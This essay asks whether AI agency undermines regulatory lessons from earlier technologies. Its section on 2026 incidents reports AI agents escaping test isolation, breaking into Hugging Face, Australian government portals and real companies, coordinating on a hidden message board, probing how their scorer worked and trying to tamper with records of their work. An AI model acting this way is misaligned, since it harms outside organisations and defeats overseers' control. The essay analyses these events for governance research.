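# Does AI agency break the lessons of earlier technologies?

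## What would it take for agency to break a technology precedent?

A technology precedent is an earlier technology or practice from which people draw a lesson for a newer one. Much of the advice on governing artificial intelligence relies on such precedents. Advocates of licensing cite government approval of medicines, advocates of arms control cite the inspection of nuclear sites, and opponents of new rules cite the early internet. Most of these older technologies did nothing until a person used them. AI agents are AI systems that receive a goal, choose steps towards it and carry them out through software or machines. They do not obviously fit the older pattern, so some writers argue that the old lessons fail. The dispute is about agency, the capacity to select and pursue actions towards a goal, which comes in degrees and does not imply consciousness.

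The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes the strongest public version of the argument that agency sets AI apart from earlier technologies. In a conversation with the journalist Maria Ressa, reported in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he said that people usually compare AI to previous technologies to play down its importance or its danger. He argued that AI is unlike the atom bomb or the printing press because "AIs are agents, not tools". Humans decide whether nuclear energy brings cheap electricity or mass death, he said, whereas AI can make decisions by itself. Harari does not conclude that all development should stop. He wants people to use existing systems in medicine and transport, but he opposes a race to superintelligence.

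In January 2026 he had used the same idea to raise a narrower legal question. He told an audience at Davos that a person decides whether a knife cuts salad or kills, but that AI is a knife that decides for itself. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he then asked whether countries will recognise AIs as legal persons, able to hold property and file lawsuits. Many legal systems already treat companies this way, as New Zealand does rivers and India does certain gods. But in all of those cases, human executives, shareholders or trustees make the decisions. An AI could run a bank account and file a lawsuit with no person making the decisions, so companies are a weak precedent for treating AIs as legal persons.

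If AI is a tool, governments can license users, inspect products and punish abuse, as they have long done with other technologies. If agency breaks those precedents, lawmakers can learn little from a century of experience with cars, medicines and reactors.

Harari also draws precedents from dealings between living agents. At Davos, according to Digital Watch, he compared AIs to immigrants, and to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries whom the British king Vortigern invited in to fight the Picts and the Scots and who then took the country. In London he observed that chickens do not control humans. But he still uses a lesson from driving in *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post about his book *Nexus*, where he complains that people are pressing the accelerator before they have learned to use the brakes. He keeps some lessons from earlier technologies and drops others, and calling AI an agent does not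 settle which ones still apply.

Some scholars reject the word "agent" for AI altogether. Margaryan's *AI is not an agent* (2025) responds to an earlier version of Harari's claim, which he made on *The Daily Show*. She argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention and regulates and reflects on its own conduct, and that current machines cannot do this. She sorts talk about AI into competitor, collaborator and tool, and prefers "tool" because it keeps a person in control. In her view, calling AI a rival takes agency from people and gives it to machines, or more accurately to those who design and control them. Her worry about who escapes blame is fair, but her definition concerns what goes on inside an agent, while lessons from old technologies mostly depend on outward facts, such as who decided, what the thing did and where it went. A trading program can make a trade that no person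 chose, even if it lacks forethought in Margaryan's sense.

### How a lesson carries over

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of an argument by analogy. If a source resembles a target in certain known respects and has a further feature, then the target plausibly has that feature or something like it. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued this way that other planets may have inhabitants, since they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as Earth does, and several have moons. The similarities were real, but the argument was weak because having a moon or an axis does little to explain why Earth has life.

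The philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relations in an analogy. Horizontal relations are the resemblances between the two cases, while vertical relations are the links within one case, such as the causal link between a planet's conditions and the life on it. The dissertation *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility in the Sciences* starts from her principle that a causal relation must connect the known similarities to the inferred one, and that there must be no compelling reason to deny such a relation in the target case.

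We can test whether a lesson from an earlier technology applies to AI by identifying the feature of the old case that produced the lesson and checking whether AI shares it. Other similarities and differences matter little, however many there are. Agency may be the most striking difference between AI and a printing press, but it breaks a lesson only if the lesson depended on the technology not having agency.

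Judges reason in much the same way. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that the maker of a bottle of ginger beer owed reasonable care to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in it, since carelessness could foreseeably hurt the consumer, who had no chance to examine the drink first. A court later extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair made a lift collapse. The principle did not help a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. Although a lift is much more like a crane than a bottle of ginger beer, the courts treated it like the ginger beer because the duty depended on the victim's inability to inspect.

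The test takes judgment, and people will disagree over how to apply it. The philosopher Paul Bartha's model also looks at the links between the shared properties and the projected one, and *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* criticizes it for leaving words such as "essential", "causal" and "relevant" ambiguous. Two people can agree on every fact about medicines and still differ over which of those facts made drug approval work.

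Drug approval is a good test case because it is among the precedents that writers on AI borrow most often. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that approval regulation deserves serious consideration for frontier AI, the most capable general models. Under such a regime, developers would need a regulator's permission before going ahead, much as drug companies need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration. The paper makes seven recommendations for work to do before regulators apply the regime.

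The lesson from medicines is that a maker must show an independent body that its product is safe before selling it. This rule exists partly because patients and doctors cannot judge a pill's safety by looking at it, while the maker can run trials. AI customers face the same gap in knowledge. A hospital that rents an AI system knows far less about it than the developer does, and even less if the system chooses its own steps.

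Another reason to trust a good drug trial as a predictor is that the pharmacy sells the same compound that was tested, and the compound does not act differently because it is in a trial. This reasoning fits AI agents badly. A developer can freeze a model, but the agent's conduct also depends on the instructions, software and account permissions that each customer adds, and on whatever the agent meets in its work. A system that could recognise a test might also behave differently in one. The rule that the maker must prove safety first still holds, but a good trial is weaker evidence of good conduct later. Trials are imperfect predictors for medicines too, since they miss rare side effects, and regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval.

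A single precedent can hold several lessons, and agency may break one without affecting the others. Agency cannot break some lessons at all. For example, a seat belt restrains a passenger in a crash whether a person or an AI was driving.

### What lessons from tools take for granted

A tool here means an artefact whose effects follow from what a user does with it on each use. Lessons from tools rest on four premises, any of which can fail while the others hold. This is a working division, not a standard list from the literature.

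One premise of technology precedents is that a person chooses each use. Rules against misuse, meaning the use of a technology to cause intended harm, depend on it most. Gun licences keep weapons from people likely to misuse them, and criminal penalties give the rest a reason not to. Harari uses his knife example to challenge this premise. If an AI agent chooses a harmful act that nobody intended, there is no one for a penalty on intentional harm to deter, though a penalty for carelessness might still deter someone.

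Product rules assume that a product's behaviour is settled at manufacture. A toaster's faults are present when it leaves the factory, so an inspector can look for them there, and a court can later ask whether they were present at the sale. Crash tests, certification, recalls and product liability (the law that makes producers pay for harm caused by defective products) all rely on this assumption. It holds less well when a system selects its actions after the sale, in circumstances its maker never saw.

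The next premise is that the technology stays where it is put, and every policy of custody and containment depends on it. Nuclear inspectors count material, seal the store and return expecting to find what they left. Export controls assume that a machine crosses a border only when somebody ships it. An AI agent with network access can act on any computer that its permissions, or gaps in other people's security, let it reach. The 2026 incidents in which agents acted outside their instructions have made whether this premise holds for AI a practical question.

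Inspection and testing also depend on the technology not responding to the rules placed on it. A bridge does not behave differently because it is being inspected. Volkswagen's diesel cars did emit less in official tests than on the road, but only because people had installed software for that purpose, and prosecutors could charge those people. The worry about AI agents is that a system pursuing a goal may treat a restriction as an obstacle and find a way around it that no engineer intended. That would be misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims or using means that its makers and users did not want.

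Many precedents depend on several premises. Nuclear arms control assumes that warheads stay in their silos and that leaders decide whether to fire them. Accident investigation depends on none of the four premises, because it requires only that accidents leave evidence and that investigators are allowed to publish their findings.

### Rival descriptions of AI

People seldom argue about the premises directly. They describe AI as a particular kind of thing, and that description implies which lessons apply. Most of the current debate relies on five descriptions, which differ in how many of the four premises they keep. In the table, vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, pay for another's wrong, and strict liability does not require proof of carelessness or intent.

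| Description of AI | Lesson it suggests | Institution it points to | Premises it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | The maker tests before sale and pays for defects | Product-safety regulators; courts applying product liability | None |
| Employee | Limit authority, supervise, and make the employer pay for wrongs | Vicarious liability; controls inside the firm | Chosen use, settled behaviour, no response to rules |
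| Animal or released organism | The keeper pays even without carelessness; assess before release | Strict liability; biosafety regulators | Chosen use, settled behaviour, staying put |
| New kind of mind or species | Settle its limits and legal standing before creating it | Treaties; legislatures | All four |
| Ordinary technology | Adapt existing rules, sector by sector, as use spreads | Existing regulators of medicine, finance and transport | None, or only by degrees |

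An employer does not choose each thing a clerk does, and expects the clerk to respond to rules. Describing an AI agent as an employee can therefore drop three of the premises behind the tool description and still offer a workable body of law. When the tool premises fail, some precedents still apply and others become relevant.

The five are a small selection. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* collects 55 analogies for AI and groups them by whether they concern what AI is (a brain, a black box, an alien), how it works (an agent, an evolutionary process, autocomplete on steroids), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave), what people use it for (a judge, a weapon, a substitute for labour), or what side effects it has (a pollutant, a source of catastrophic risk). "Agent" and "tool" are not opposites here, because "agent" describes how AI works and "tool"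 describes how people relate to it. A program that picks its own steps can also be equipment to which its owner owes nothing. This classification resolves part of the disagreement between Harari and Margaryan, but not all of it, since Margaryan denies that the machine has agency at all.

Maas argues that such words affect policy at every stage, from which inventions engineers pursue to how judges read a statute. In his Soviet example, Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the comparison of man and machine, and Soviet scientists came to see computers only as "tools to think with". Research moved towards managing large systems, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987, four years after the US defence research agency DARPA had begun a $1 billion programme to build machines that think. The US military's word "cyberspace" cast the internet as another domain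 of conflict beside land, sea, air and space, which widened the military's part in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command.

The comparison a court chooses can decide who is liable, even when the facts are the same. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for content that their users post. A chatbot's maker may get some of that protection if courts liken the chatbot to a search engine, but is responsible for what the chatbot produces if they treat it as a provider of content in its own right. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals in combat, and these comparisons lead to very different conclusions about whether the weapons are legal under the laws of war.

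*Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, The Regulatory Review's summary of Maas's work, singles out treating AI as a product as a likely choice for regulators. This approach is attractive because the agencies and case law already exist. Maas objects that product rules can miss risks that arise during development, before there is anything to sell, and harms to fundamental rights that do not look like harms to consumers. Neither gap has much to do with agency, since both would remain even if AI systems never chose an action. Critics who blame agency whenever a precedent fits AI badly will misjudge what needs replacing.

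Maas holds that an analogy cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less tenuous and more or less suitable for a purpose. That is right for descriptions such as "AI is an employee", which may be neither true nor false. A lesson such as "If firms must pay for what their AI agents do, they will supervise them" has to meet a stricter standard, because it is a claim about cause and effect that evidence can count against.

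## How much do today's AI systems act on their own?

How far AI strains the four premises depends on how much a system does without direction, and computer scientists have never agreed on how much independence makes something an agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions. The broadest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, counts anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through effectors, which includes a thermostat. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues also requires the system's actions to consistently serve a goal over an extended period, without anyone having specified its behaviour in advance. This excludes the thermostat, because its maker fixed all its responses.

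Atoosa Kasirzadeh, of Carnegie Mellon University, and Iason Gabriel, of Google DeepMind, replace the yes-or-no question with four scales that run from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. At level 0 a system can act only as its principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts) dictates, and at level 5 it performs every task without oversight. Efficacy is the power to change the environment. Its score depends on how much the system can change and whether it works in a simulation, through human intermediaries or directly in the physical world. Goal complexity runs from having no goal, through breaking a goal into parts and balancing them, to generating new goals without limit. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, from a single game to all human cognitive work.

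Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four systems: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model given tools such as a web browser; and Waymo's self-driving car. They did not score the thermostat or the 2026 coding agent. The table's rows for those two are based on their level descriptions, and both are open to argument.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
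|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Coding agent of 2026 with internet access | 3–4 | 3–4 | 4 | 3–4 |

The thermostat scores as high on efficacy as Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it switches a physical boiler with no person in between. Efficacy alone is therefore a poor measure of danger, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the scores they assign as rough guides. The coding agent is hard to place because none of the three environments quite fits a live server, which is neither a simulation nor a tangible object, and which the agent can change without a human intermediary.

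Each score applies to a model in a particular set-up. The same model scores lower in a chat window than with a browser and a command line, so a developer can change its profile without altering the model. None of the scales measures how a system responds to limits people place on it, although this matters a great deal when applying lessons from older technologies.

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways an observer can predict what a thing will do: from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as having beliefs and desires and asking what a rational being with those beliefs and desires would do. He called the third method the intentional stance. It adds almost nothing to our understanding of a thermostat, because we can predict what a thermostat will do from its design. Against a chess program it is the only practical method, because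 no human opponent can calculate the next move from the code, but anyone can assume that the program is trying to win. Dennett thought that a thing whose behaviour this method reliably predicts really does have beliefs and desires. His critics reply that he has confused a useful way of talking with a fact about the thing. We can use the method to predict behaviour without settling that dispute.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

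Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring goal complexity by how long people need to do the tasks that a system completes. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of this. Its 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more.

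METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure no longer separates the strongest models well. A 16-hour horizon means that a system succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a human expert 16 hours, not that it works alone for 16 hours. Most employers would want to check the work of a system that fails that often. The horizon also does not measure what an agent does when it cannot finish a task, which is the subject of some of the most informative evidence from 2026.

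### The incidents of 2026

In early July OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task an agent had to exploit a flaw in an assigned program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents obtained both by exploiting a shared internal service. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took some private data. Later they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

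OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, some of which passed parts of it on. Agents also adopted common signals for pausing or vetoing a plan.

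Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the test's makers had accidentally included flaws that no one can exploit. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had all failed to solve the same 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the published paper on the test and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI gives more weight to the agents' search for solutions online, though it also describes their worry about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how agents had obtained the flags, so they gained nothing by the attack.

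This may have been partly a configuration error. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it applies to public products and without the monitoring it already used on many training runs. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In a test it built afterwards, the software and instructions that surround the public ChatGPT reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. One of its teams had also seen agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not know what it meant.

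These failures explain why nobody stopped the agents sooner, but not why the agents chose to attack. OpenAI had tested the isolation, but the agents got past it through previously unknown flaws. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task. One paused for that reason, then resumed when another agent posted a go-ahead it had no authority to give. Others declined to take part, and one described what it saw on the board as "clearly unethical". OpenAI also found that agents had probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often during an earlier training run, and that training had rewarded this. OpenAI had therefore partly caused the tendency itself, although nobody there had asked for it.

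Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account of the breach, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. The investigators' evidence also suggests this. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood notes that agents tried to tamper with records of their own work but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigators had six days on site and relied on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They did not check OpenAI's own claims, which were outside the terms of their investigation.

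Anthropic responded to the news by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), identifies six runs, across three incidents, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The models were told to capture a flag on another machine and that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. They were given no limits on where to look. They did have internet access, because Anthropic and its contractor Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

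In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, obtaining credentials and several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually identified the company as real in its reasoning but did not stop. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had written early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then concluded that the internet it was using was fake, partly because the computer's date was 2026. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it realized the target was real.

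Anthropic calls these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That reading fits most of the evidence. The path to the internet was open, the models attacked things because people had told them to, and a person given the same false briefing might have made the same first moves. It does not fit the four Opus 4.7 runs, which continued after the model no longer held the false belief, and Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour. Anthropic also warns against reading a trend into the newest model's decision to stop, since the three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

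Both companies had at least asked for hacking of some kind, but in the Australian case OpenAI had asked only for research. In June, during internal training and evaluation, it gave a model the task of researching government spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in the state of Victoria. When the model had trouble getting the figures, it took steps that nobody had authorised. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, it entered non-public areas of a government statistics portal for Medicare (Australia's public health insurance), ran commands, read internal files and credentials, and saved files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached medical records.

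Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak* quotes OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, as saying that the company's models had reached government sites in ways nobody had directed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learnt of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September. Kwon apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated".

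Kwon also told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the week before, an alarm had allowed the company to warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. Better alarms would have shortened the Medicare breach, but their absence does not explain why a model that met an obstacle while looking up medicine spending went around it. The Australian government is still reviewing the case, so the account so far comes largely from OpenAI.

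OpenAI has confirmed that its agents reached data in at least five Australian government websites and has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon told the hearing that the company had found no other Australian cases, but it is still reviewing past tests, so more cases may emerge. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had looked for similar Australian breaches by its own models and found none.

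Which cases are known depends on what developers look for and choose to disclose. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had earlier hijacked a German wiki, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had written about it. The Hugging Face, Anthropic and Medicare breaches all took place in developers' own training and tests, so they are good evidence of what agents can do but weak evidence of how often agents do it for ordinary customers.

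### Objections that AI has no agency

In *Mind the Gap*, published in March 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, Osmond and Jego survey eleven official and industry frameworks and find that most describe AI agents in terms borrowed from human thought. In their account, a language model only predicts text. An ordinary program around it runs that text as a command, feeds back the result and repeats. They treat autonomy as only the absence of a human confirmation step in that loop. On this view, an advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older one with permission to change a database has a good deal. They conclude that the agent's behaviour is "strictly bounded" by its instructions, its permissions and the surrounding program, and that regulators should govern those.

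Much of this holds up. Anthropic's incidents depended on a network setting, and OpenAI's hundredfold figure came from changing what surrounded the model. But in the Hugging Face case, the agents went beyond the permissions OpenAI had given them. Osmond and Jego make an exception for developers who fail to build adequate access controls. If every escape counts as such a failure, no escape could be evidence against the claim, and "bounded" means only that software cannot do what computers make impossible. What the agents could do in July depended partly on flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about. Permissions limit an agent's options, but the agent still chooses among them, and Osmond and Jego say that the developer inherently cannot foresee its intermediate steps. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the developer's choices determine what the agent does.

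They also object to treating autonomy as a matter of degree, because a system either runs in such a loop or does not. The loop does mark a real threshold, but agents past it still differ in how long they run, how much they can access and how often a person checks them, and a regulator would need to know all of that.

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, reject the idea that agency is a measurable property of an individual system, an assumption that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel share with most of computer science. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency emerges from social interaction, is inseparable from accountability, and can vary with the observer and the legal setting. They add that companies may benefit from persuading the public that their models are agents, because blame then shifts from the developer to an opaque machine.

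The Hugging Face attack gives this view some support. The agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, and one dropped its objection because of a message from another, so asking how much agency each had in isolation would be misleading. The warning about blame is also reasonable, since a story about rogue AI can distract from people's failure to watch the tests and to act on a signal in May. Who should answer for the harm is a separate question that depends on law and custom. Even if OpenAI is fully responsible, no one there chose Hugging Face as a target.

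Margaryan judges agency by capacities within the individual, and she denies that machines have forethought or reflect on their conduct. The incidents make it hard to deny forethought, at least as a description of behaviour, because agents divided up work, planned ahead and ran trials for later use. Some also checked their conduct against their instructions and stopped, but it is much less clear whether they reflected in her sense. A model's written reasoning may not match the process that produces its actions, and Mythos 5 reasoned its way out of a correct suspicion.

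Her standard would also exclude many animals. A dog that bites a visitor probably does not reflect on its conduct, yet its owner did not choose the bite. Philosophers who rank kinds of agency by the ability to reflect usually grant dogs the simpler kind. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account does not require human-like mental states. Their example is a robot that successfully crosses a room without holding beliefs about the room as a person would.

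Dennett's method of explaining behavior by attributing beliefs is useful here. OpenAI's investigators attribute the agents' days of pointless effort to a false belief that the scorer would check their method, and Anthropic attributes its breaches to a false belief that the targets were simulated. Without those beliefs in the explanation, the conduct looks random. "Belief" here can mean whatever state in the system plays that role, without implying that anything felt convinced.

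There is strong evidence that AI agents choose their own means, but weak evidence that they have goals of their own. They have chosen their own means over several days, including some that their developers had tried to rule out. Anthropic saw no run in which a model pursued a goal of its own. Some of OpenAI's agents did drop their assigned tasks to gather access and credentials for the group, but that work still grew out of an attempt to pass the test.

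An AI system's choice of how to pursue a goal is enough to put the four premises in doubt. No person chose the intrusion into the Medicare portal, and the Hugging Face agents did not stay where OpenAI had put them. Those agents also studied the rules for scoring them and looked for ways around those rules, which a bridge or a bottle of medicine cannot do. Investigators established these facts about the agents' conduct from logs and transcripts. If the agents were found to be conscious, that would affect how people ought to treat them, but it would not change what they did.

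## Was any earlier technology only a neutral tool?

Most philosophers of technology would dispute that earlier technologies were only tools, though people often assume this when they contrast those technologies with AI agents. These philosophers reject the value-neutrality thesis, which holds that an artefact is neither good nor bad in itself and that moral judgement applies only to what people do with it.

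Explicit defences of the thesis that technology is neutral are rare. Heyndels (2023) named one clear exception, the philosopher Joseph Pitt. In *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies*, Pitt (2014) argues that a value is something a person holds and acts on, so no artefact can contain one. On this view, the drawings of a bridge show lengths and materials but no values. The designer's wishes may explain the bridge's shape, but they belong to the designer rather than the bridge.

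The thesis keeps blame on people, who can answer for what they did, and it explains how one object can serve opposite ends. The philosopher John Danaher observes, in an essay published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that it also seems to absolve inventors of the harm their creations do. In Simon Fraser University's *On Guns and other Devices*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg describes how the US National Rifle Association uses the thesis to oppose gun control, on the ground that only the user matters. But Pitt's premise doesn't rule out gun control. A person can agree that a rifle holds no values and still want to restrict rifles because they make killing easier.

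Several of Pitt's critics focus on effects of this kind. David Morrow argues that a technology can lead well-meaning people to act badly by changing what is cheap or easy for them. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025) assess his debate with Pitt in *The Ethics of Technology*. In *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, Costa and Andrade (2024) call Pitt's defence of neutrality the best one but reject it, and want designers to consider moral values while they build.

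### Can a design settle a political question?

The political theorist Langdon Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, argued that a device can have consequences before anyone uses it for its stated purpose. His best-known example is about 200 low overpasses on the parkways of Long Island, New York, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. In Winner's account, Robert Moses, who oversaw many of the region's roads and parks from the 1920s, ordered them that low to keep out twelve-foot-tall buses. Poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly used public transport, would then struggle to reach Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated public park. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses.

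The sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story about Moses's low bridges to two interviews that Caro held decades later, one with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and one with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who had measured a bridge with a yardstick and inferred Moses's motive. Joerges found no earlier source. American parkways generally excluded buses and lorries, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to, and people could reach the Long Island beaches by other roads. Moses did veto a railway branch to Jones Beach, though historians disagree about why.

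Later measurements partly support Caro. In 2017 the city planning historian Thomas Campanella compared bridge clearances on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those on other parkways of the period. He used 20 bridges from each group, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*. Newsday's *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism* reports that the Southern State clearances were usually a foot or more lower. The eastbound average was 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, according to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*. Campanella has little doubt that Moses was a bigot, but he writes in Bunk's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* that he had always had doubts about the bridge story.

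Shapiro's explanation fits both the legal ban and the low bridges. Ein Habar (2023), in *Path Dependence*, quotes him as saying that "you could change the legislation. You can't change a bridge after it's up". The ban made the low bridges redundant when Moses built them, but the bridges would remain if a later government repealed it. This is a good reason to think a design can outlast a rule. The evidence that Moses chose the height for racial reasons is weaker, and there is little evidence that the bridges themselves kept many people off the beach. Winner (2020), in *The whale and the reactor*, nevertheless stood by the story.

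His argument would hold without the Moses example. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines for his Chicago reaper factory. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years. By then he had achieved his purpose, which was to replace the skilled men who had organised a union with unskilled workers who could run the machines.

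Pitt could reply that the hostility was McCormick's, not the machines'. That reply works less well against Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. The machine cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each one cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s. Two scholars who studied the case concluded that the developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry.

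The harvester was only partly a tool, in that its effect on small farms did not follow from how any one grower used it on any one day. A defender of neutrality can still maintain that it held no values.

### How do technologies shape choices?

The French sociologist Bruno Latour (1994), in *On Technical Mediation*, rejected both sides of the argument about guns. He argued that a person and a gun together can do what neither would do alone. Someone who means only to injure another person may kill because they are holding a gun. FutureLearn, an online course provider, explains his view by contrasting an intermediary, which only passes on a person's intention, with a mediator, which helps determine how the person carries it out. Santa Clara University's *Time to re-think a bad slogan* makes a related point about habit, that owning a gun compels nobody to kill but can incline an owner to act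 in certain ways.

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek applied similar ideas to medicine. An ultrasound scan during pregnancy presents the fetus as a possible patient. If the scan reveals a serious condition, the parents may have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy, and even refusing the scan becomes a decision. The parents still choose, but the technology has changed the decisions they face.

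Latour calls such objects actors, a term that can be confused with AI agents. An automatic door closer, one of his examples, hinders small children, frail people and anyone carrying parcels, but it does not choose whom to hinder. The editors who introduce Latour's *Where Are the Missing Masses?* explain that he does not claim machines think as people do or decide how to act, only that their behaviour often plays a comparable role.

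### Can technology escape control without wanting anything?

An older idea, often called autonomous technology, concerns whole systems more than single artefacts. In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French thinker Jacques Ellul wrote about "technique", meaning every method that people adopt for its efficiency, including methods of administration and propaganda as well as machines. Once a more efficient method exists, a firm or state that declines it risks losing to one that adopts it. People still make choices, but the pressure to be efficient largely determines them in advance. Ellul concluded that technique follows its own logic and that moral and political judgement no longer directs it.

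Winner examined this tradition in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and summarized its theory in 1980. Large technical systems gain momentum, societies respond to what those systems seem to require, and people adjust their goals to suit the technology they have. A city that relies on cars, for example, must keep roads open and fuel flowing, and its officials come to treat those needs as fixed. The theory does not require cars or roads to have goals.

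Some writers go further and argue that a technology can require a particular political order. Friedrich Engels argued in 1872 that a cotton mill imposes discipline on its workers whoever owns it, because they must keep time with the steam engine. Winner thought the atom bomb required a strict chain of command, but he left open whether factories and railways really need the hierarchies that usually run them. He also worried about a plan to fuel reactors with recycled plutonium. Thieves could use the plutonium in weapons, so governments would feel pressure to watch nuclear workers and ordinary citizens. After a theft, the case for suspending their rights would seem overwhelming.

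The environmentalist Denis Hayes had written that safe reliance on nuclear power might be possible only in a totalitarian state. France has since used recycled plutonium in its reactors for decades and remains a democracy, which is strong evidence against Hayes's claim. Winner's claim was more modest, since he allowed that nothing is "required" in an absolute sense. His concern about security still matters for AI agents, because strict efforts to contain them could also mean monitoring computer users more closely.

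Ellul's account leaves too little room for societies to refuse a technology. The US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner in 1971, and a year later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against ballistic missiles. Winner's version allows for such cases. He argued that a society has by far the most freedom when it first introduces a technology, and loses that freedom as money, equipment and habits build up around the first design. Institutions may then be unable to change course in practice, even though it remains possible in principle.

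### What did Norbert Wiener warn about?

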